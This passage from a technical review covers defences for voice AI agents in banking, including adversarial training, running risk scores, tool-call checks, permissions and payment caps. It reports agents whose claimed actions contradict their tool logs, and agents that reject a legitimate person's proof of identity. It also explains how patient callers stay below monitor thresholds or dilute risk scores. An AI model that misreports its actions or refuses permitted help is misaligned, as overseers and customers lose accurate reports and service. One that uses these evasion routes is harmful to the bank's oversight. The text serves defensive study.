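
$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ that moves the model furthest from the safe response $y_{\text{safe}}$. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make that response more likely despite the change. As the model improves, the developer has to compute new attacks against it.

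According to a review by Feng and colleagues, Alexos and colleagues did this in 2025 with a system that combined a speech encoder with the language model FLAN-T5, using synthetic recordings of harmful requests. This made the system safer than standard safety training did. The review gives no success rates and no information about how the training affected responses to harmless requests.

The computation needed to generate attacks during training limits how thorough adversarial training can be. If the developer takes 20 steps to compute each attack, training needs about 21 times as many gradient calculations as usual. Attackers can take many more steps on a single recording. Djanibekov and colleagues needed 600 to 800 steps to jailbreak Qwen2-Audio for 80% of their requests, and AudioHijack uses 2,000 to 3,000. A model that resists short attacks may therefore still fail against longer ones.

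Harmful recordings for training are also scarce. Feng and colleagues explain that *SEA*, a 2025 method unrelated to the scam test of the same name, trains the model on synthetic embeddings, which are vectors that imitate those a malicious recording would produce. The developer therefore doesn't have to collect or synthesise the audio. But vectors that imitate ordinary harmful speech may not resemble those produced by adversarial audio, so good results against harmful speech would not guarantee protection against adversarial audio.

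Lu and colleagues object more broadly that training a model against injected instructions can fail on attacks missing from the training data and can make the model worse at following legitimate instructions. Their own system has the advantage that an operator can switch it off for recordings that seem harmless, whereas training changes the model's parameters and so affects every conversation.

Steering, patching and training can't yet be ranked fairly because the studies used different models, attacks and measures of success. Feng and colleagues tested none of these methods.

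## Monitoring calls and limiting what the agent may do

A business that rents a closed model cannot read the model's attention weights or retrain it, but the business can record what happens on each call and restrict what the agent's tools will do. Behavioural monitoring means watching the conversation and the agent's actions for signs of abuse, whatever the audio contains. Li and colleagues recommend it because the attacker in Aegis could still obtain higher credit limits and plant false information after losing direct access to customer records. They suggest slowing down abusive callers and using a real-time risk model to pass suspicious calls to a human, but they tested neither.

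### What a monitor records

The log should contain what each side says, every refusal, the result of every identity check, and every tool call with its details and outcome. The application can write this log because it runs the checks and the tools, whereas the agent's own account is not reliable enough. In their first benchmark, Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 cases in which an agent announced an action that the record of its tool calls contradicted, and ten of the eleven agents did this at least once. They also point out that the final state of an account doesn't show whether the agent revealed personal details.

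Several failed identity checks may mean the caller is guessing. A caller who repeats a refused request with a new reason each time may be trying to wear the agent down. A tool call that nobody asked for could come from a hijacked recording. Many similar calls in a short time suggest an automated caller trying one story on different accounts.

A monitor can look for similar calls without listening to them. *Robocalls* (2026) describes earlier work that used only call records, which show who called whom. The researchers linked the calls into a network and searched it for clusters of fraud. Analysing what callers say is harder because the software has to work during the call, using only the conversation so far.

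### A running risk score

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so a monitor adds them up over the call. *SafeDream* (2026), a system that detects gradual jailbreaks, does this with an established statistical method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+\Lambda_t-\kappa)$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ measures how risky turn $t$ looks, $\kappa$ is the average of that measure in harmless conversations, and $G_t$ is the running score, which starts at 0. The additions and subtractions roughly cancel in a harmless conversation, but in a sustained attack most turns look riskier than that average, so the score climbs until it reaches the alarm level.

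The table applies the same idea to a bank call, with invented numbers. Each suspicious sign adds 3 points, and the monitor subtracts 1 point every turn. At 5 points, the software requires approval in the customer's banking app. At 8, it transfers the call to a human.

| Turn | What happens | Points added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The call comes from a number with three failed calls that day | 3 | 2 |
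| 2 | The caller gives a wrong security answer | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | The caller gives the right answer | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | The caller asks for a higher credit limit and the agent refuses | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | The caller asks again, with a new reason | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | The caller asks again and says that a manager has agreed | 3 | 6: approval in the app |
| 7 | The caller says that his phone is broken and asks again | 3 | 8: transfer to a human |

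An honest customer who gives one wrong answer and later repeats one request would not score above 2, because the ordinary turns in between lower the score.

If the software averaged the scores of the messages, an attack could stay below the blocking threshold however long it went on. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, gives the example of four messages that each score 0.5, and so average 0.5, when the threshold is 0.7. Corll's formula instead takes the highest single score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that look suspicious. All four messages count as suspicious, so the conversation scores 0.95 and the software blocks it. The formula also adds points for more than one kind of suspicious message, steadily rising scores and near-repetition.

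### What follows an alarm

*A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. Below the lower one, the agent carries on. Between the two, the software can switch off powerful tools, ask for confirmation or audit the session more strictly. Above the higher one, the software blocks the action.

Slowing the caller down works best against attacks that need many tries. Playing twenty of Feng and colleagues' recordings would take about two minutes and twenty seconds, or nearly twelve minutes with a 30-second wait between tries. An honest customer who needs a second try would lose half a minute. The wait should apply to the account or the phone number, since otherwise the attacker can avoid it by starting another call.

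The same applies to ending a call, which lets the attacker start again unless the score carries over to the next call. The application also has to cancel any tool calls in progress.

A human can judge an unusual story better than a fixed rule can, though fraudsters deceive call-centre staff too. Staff time is also limited. If a monitor wrongly flags 120 calls a day and each takes ten minutes to review, staff spend 20 hours a day on false alarms. In *Bank impersonation*, an opinion piece for the payments industry, Rivner (2026) warns that attackers can target thousands of a bank's customers at once and overwhelm the people who review alerts. He advises banks to find out in advance how many alerts their staff can handle, and to raise an alert for a combination of signs, such as a new recipient, a large amount and a new device.

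### How monitors have done in tests

The available tests used text conversations, simulated agents and scam calls to people, so they don't show how many attacks a monitor would catch on a bank's voice line. Corll tested the formula on 10,654 written conversations, where it caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. If a bank received 10,000 calls and 100 were attacks, those rates would give about 91 correct alarms and 119 false ones.

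The detection rate probably overstates how well Corll's software works. The software looks for phrases in a few categories, such as claims that an administrator has approved something, and Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences chosen to fit those categories. On two other collections, which contained social engineering and gradual escalation in innocent language, the formula detected no attacks. A fraudster's polite request for a higher credit limit would be an attack of this kind.

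The detector by Yu, Guo and colleagues monitors what the agent does as well as what the user writes. It computes 42 features of a session, including denied actions, new email recipients and a shift to riskier tools. A small classifier turns these into a risk score before each important action. The researchers generated 12,000 text sessions from templates and kept 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks.

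| What the detector uses | Recall | Precision | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 25% | 100% | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| The current message | 15% | 100% | 15% | 43 ms |
| The last three messages | 55% | 99% | 77% | 43 ms |
| Features of the whole session | 66% | 90% | 92% | 4.6 ms |

Recall is lower than the share of attacks stopped because the researchers scored each stage of a session separately. A detector that misses the early stages can still stop the attack before it does harm. If half of the stages tested were harmless, the last row implies a false alarm rate of about 7% per stage. A long call would have many stages, so the share of honest callers who trigger a false alarm could be much higher.

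The test was also close to circular. Yu, Guo and colleagues labelled a session as an attack if, for example, the agent read a sensitive file and sent data to an outsider, and one of the detector's features measures the distance between those two events. The training and test sessions also came from the same templates. The results support looking at the whole session, but they give little evidence of how well the detector would catch an unfamiliar kind of fraud.

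Scam-call detectors deal with real conversational patterns, though they protect people rather than agents. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested its detector on 76 harmless conversations that resembled scams, such as real fraud alerts from banks and family requests for help. The detector wrongly flagged five of them (6.6%). The study calls this rate a realistic upper bound, but with so few conversations the true rate could be as high as 14.5%.

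*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes a detector that updates its risk score during a call. It made useful predictions before the call ended, but the researchers did not measure how long after the start of the fraud those predictions came. This delay matters to a bank because an alarm cannot stop a transfer that has already been made. The study recommends using the scores to prompt a review, not to block calls automatically.

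### Callers who stay below the threshold

A patient caller can defeat a running score by behaving normally between attempts. In the invented example, one suspicious sign every three turns produces scores of 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and never triggers an alarm. Corll's formula has a similar weakness. Four messages that each score 0.3 give a conversation with no other messages a score of 0.75, which is enough to block it. Adding four harmless messages lowers the score to 0.525. Harmless opening messages had diluted 15 of the 54 attacks that Corll's software missed.

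Tracking activity across calls would help. For example, a bank could count failed identity checks per account over a week instead of starting again with each call. Rivner also suggests watching for preparation, such as a changed phone number or disabled notifications, before any money moves. But a caller who has a stolen code, passes the identity check the first time and makes one ordinary request may leave no sign of fraud.

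### Attacks that take one turn

A hijacked recording can trigger a tool call in the agent's first answer, before there are any failed checks or repeated requests to count, so the tool call may be the only evidence. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents, checks tool calls in two stages. A fast classifier flags calls that are dangerous in themselves. A language model then checks each flagged call against the conversation to determine whether the user's request justified it.

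The researchers tested this monitor on 10,007 commands that agents wanted to run on a computer. With the small model Qwen3.5-2B as the judge, the monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. GPT-5-nano lowered the false alarm rate to 0.67% but took 3.8 times as long. The malicious examples all used the same command in different conversations, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise other attacks.

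*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) proposes a similar check for agents that use websites. The check blocks actions outside the scope of the user's task. In the calendar attack by Chen and colleagues, the user had only asked about a recording. Such checks might let the agent list the user's events, which looks harmless, but stop it from emailing them to a stranger. An unauthorised web search would be harder to catch because it could plausibly be part of answering the question.

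These checks depend on a correct record of what the user asked for. If someone has tampered with the speech recogniser, as in the experiment by Krčo and colleagues, the transcript can contain a request for a transfer that the user never made. A monitor that receives only the transcript would then classify the transfer as justified. Giving the monitor the audio might expose the mismatch with the transcript, but adversarial audio could also affect a monitor built on an audio-language model.

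When several people are talking, the monitor must also identify who made the request. *μ-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents in shared conversations and examined unauthorised tool calls in tasks that had apparently succeeded. It describes agents that applied a permission too broadly or attributed words to the wrong speaker. A log that records only whether the agent completed the task would not show these errors.

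### Identity checks and permissions outside the model

Monitoring helps only if it detects the attack, whereas a limit in the surrounding software applies even when an attack goes unnoticed. An identity check in software, like the one for the query-only agents in Aegis, stops callers who give a wrong answer and then try to persuade the agent to let them through. It can also reject an honest caller if the agent mishears the answer.

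An agent with minimal permissions has only the tools it needs. An agent that summarises voicemails but has no email tool cannot leak a calendar by email, even if an attacker fully controls the model. The application can also withdraw tools during a conversation. For instance, it could switch off transfers as soon as the agent receives an outside recording and restore them once the user confirms what they want.

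Limiting the agent also means it can do less for honest callers. They may have to use the app or wait for a member of staff, which is especially hard for people who call because they find the app difficult. A bank can reduce this burden by restricting actions according to the harm they could do. Blocking a card, for example, is much easier to reverse than sending money abroad.

### Confirmation through a second channel

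Before a payment goes through, the software can show the amount and recipient in the customer's banking app and wait for approval. This stops a cloned voice, a hijacked recording or a backdoor from moving money unnoticed, because the attacker would also need the customer's phone or cooperation. The details on the screen must come from the tool call itself, since a manipulated model might describe the payment incorrectly. Confirmation requests from the model, such as Voxtral-Mini's, give weaker protection because the attacker may be able to make the model skip them.

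One-time codes are a poor second channel if the customer can read them out to a fraudster. Varghese (2026) reports in *More UAE banks now tighten security with biometrics logins, AI fraud checks* that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates told banks to stop sending codes by text message or email by the end of March 2026. The banks are replacing the codes with in-app approval, biometrics and risk-based checks.

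Fraudsters can still persuade customers to approve a payment. British customers lost £576.4 million in 2025 through payments they had authorised themselves, 19% more than the year before, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026). The new rules in the Emirates also require banks to detect whether a customer is on a call, which may mean a fraudster is giving them instructions. A bank with a voice agent would have to distinguish such calls from calls to its own agent, or it would mistake customers who are talking to the agent for victims of fraud.

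Confirmation in an app takes an honest caller a few seconds if the phone is at hand, but it excludes people without a smartphone and can fail those who are calling because they have lost theirs. These callers need another route, such as visiting a branch or getting a call back on a number the bank already holds, and that route must be equally hard to abuse.

### Caps on amounts

A cap on payments limits the damage from an attack but does not prevent it. If an automated caller succeeds on ten of 1,000 calls, a limit of £200 per account keeps the total loss to £2,000. The software has to add up payments across calls, because a limit of £500 per payment would still allow ten payments of £490.

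*RATION* (2026) keeps such totals for agents that handle tasks like refunds and goodwill credits. Before each tool call, it compares the number of calls and the accumulated amounts with set limits. It blocks a call that would break a fixed rule. If a call exceeds a softer threshold based on normal behaviour, it holds the call and sends the agent feedback.

Two details of this design need care in a system open to fraudsters. First, blocked and held calls do not count towards the totals. This makes sense for tracking money, but ten blocked attempts would leave the total at zero, so the system needs a separate count to track suspicion. Second, each hold raises the soft threshold by half, presumably to avoid repeatedly interrupting legitimate work. Five holds would raise a £100 threshold to about £760, so a persistent fraudster could make larger transactions without triggering a hold, unless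 a fixed limit stops them first.

Honest customers notice a cap on payments only when they need to make a large one. They then need further approval, and the delay can be costly if, say, they are about to complete a house purchase.

### Keeping recordings apart from instructions

The application can send an outside recording to a model that has no tools and pass only that model's written summary to the agent. An attacker who hijacks the first model then cannot directly trigger a tool call. The summary could still contain a falsehood, a phishing link or an instruction to the agent, so the application should not let a summary authorise any action.

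This separation makes the agent somewhat less convenient, because a user who asks it to follow the instructions in a voicemail must confirm again before it acts. The separation also works only if the recording arrives on its own, for example as an uploaded file. On a phone line, a bank could tell its agent to ignore recorded speech, but that rule might also exclude people who speak through a speech synthesiser.

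### What financial regulators recommend

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June. The draft proposed limits on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain amounts, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

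The board strengthened its advice on agents in the final version, published on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the board now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the board also recommends testing and continuous monitoring in proportion to the risk.

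The board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people. An agent may not show the warning signs that a supervisor would look for in an employee. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final report warns that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank would therefore have to recheck its thresholds after each such change. The guidance is not binding and lets each firm choose its own triggers.

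### Honest callers who look suspicious

Failed identity checks are among the clearest signs of an impostor, but they also happen when an agent mishears a customer. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on customer-service tasks over a simulated phone line. In the retail tasks, giving the callers varied accents lowered the completion rate by an average of about 10 percentage points (18 for xAI, 11 for OpenAI and 1 for Google).

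Identity checks were the main obstacle in the 91 failed conversations the researchers examined. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and some stopped responding after repeated failures. The callers were synthetic voices, the models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and the study does not report failed identity checks by accent. Still, it gives good reason to expect that a monitor would flag some groups of customers more often than others. In the invented scoring example, three misheard answers in a row would take an honest caller from 0 to 6, the score the fraudster reached in turn 6.

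Asking the caller to repeat the answer may not solve the problem. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) concludes from existing benchmarks that an agent that asks for clarification does not necessarily go on to complete the task. Having callers enter account numbers and PINs on a keypad would avoid mishearing, though some callers cannot easily use one. The software could also give fewer points for a failed check when the speech recogniser was unsure of the words.

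Persistence is an equally ambiguous sign. In 44.4% of the calls that received a verdict in the second benchmark by Meyer and colleagues, the caller passed the identity check but the agent then failed to make the required change to the account. A customer who notices such an error has good reason to ask again, and perhaps to get angry. The monitor should therefore check the tool log before it counts a repeated request as suspicious.

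An agent can also become too suspicious to accept proof. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents immediately treated an email asking for help as social engineering. The sender, a tester, offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof of identity. Both agents rejected the offer without seriously considering that the sender might be telling the truth, and they regarded this as a success. A real customer in the same position could not have got help from either agent, so an alarm should lead to a different way of proving identity.

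An overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate among a minority of callers. If a monitor flags 1% of 9,000 callers with common accents and 10% of 1,000 others, its overall rate is only 1.9%. The tests by Corll and by Yu, Guo and colleagues used text, so they could not measure this difference, and *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* acknowledges that its English recordings do not cover regional accents. A bank would have to measure false alarms separately for different accents and speech impairments, using recordings of real people, before using a risk score to decide who gets served.
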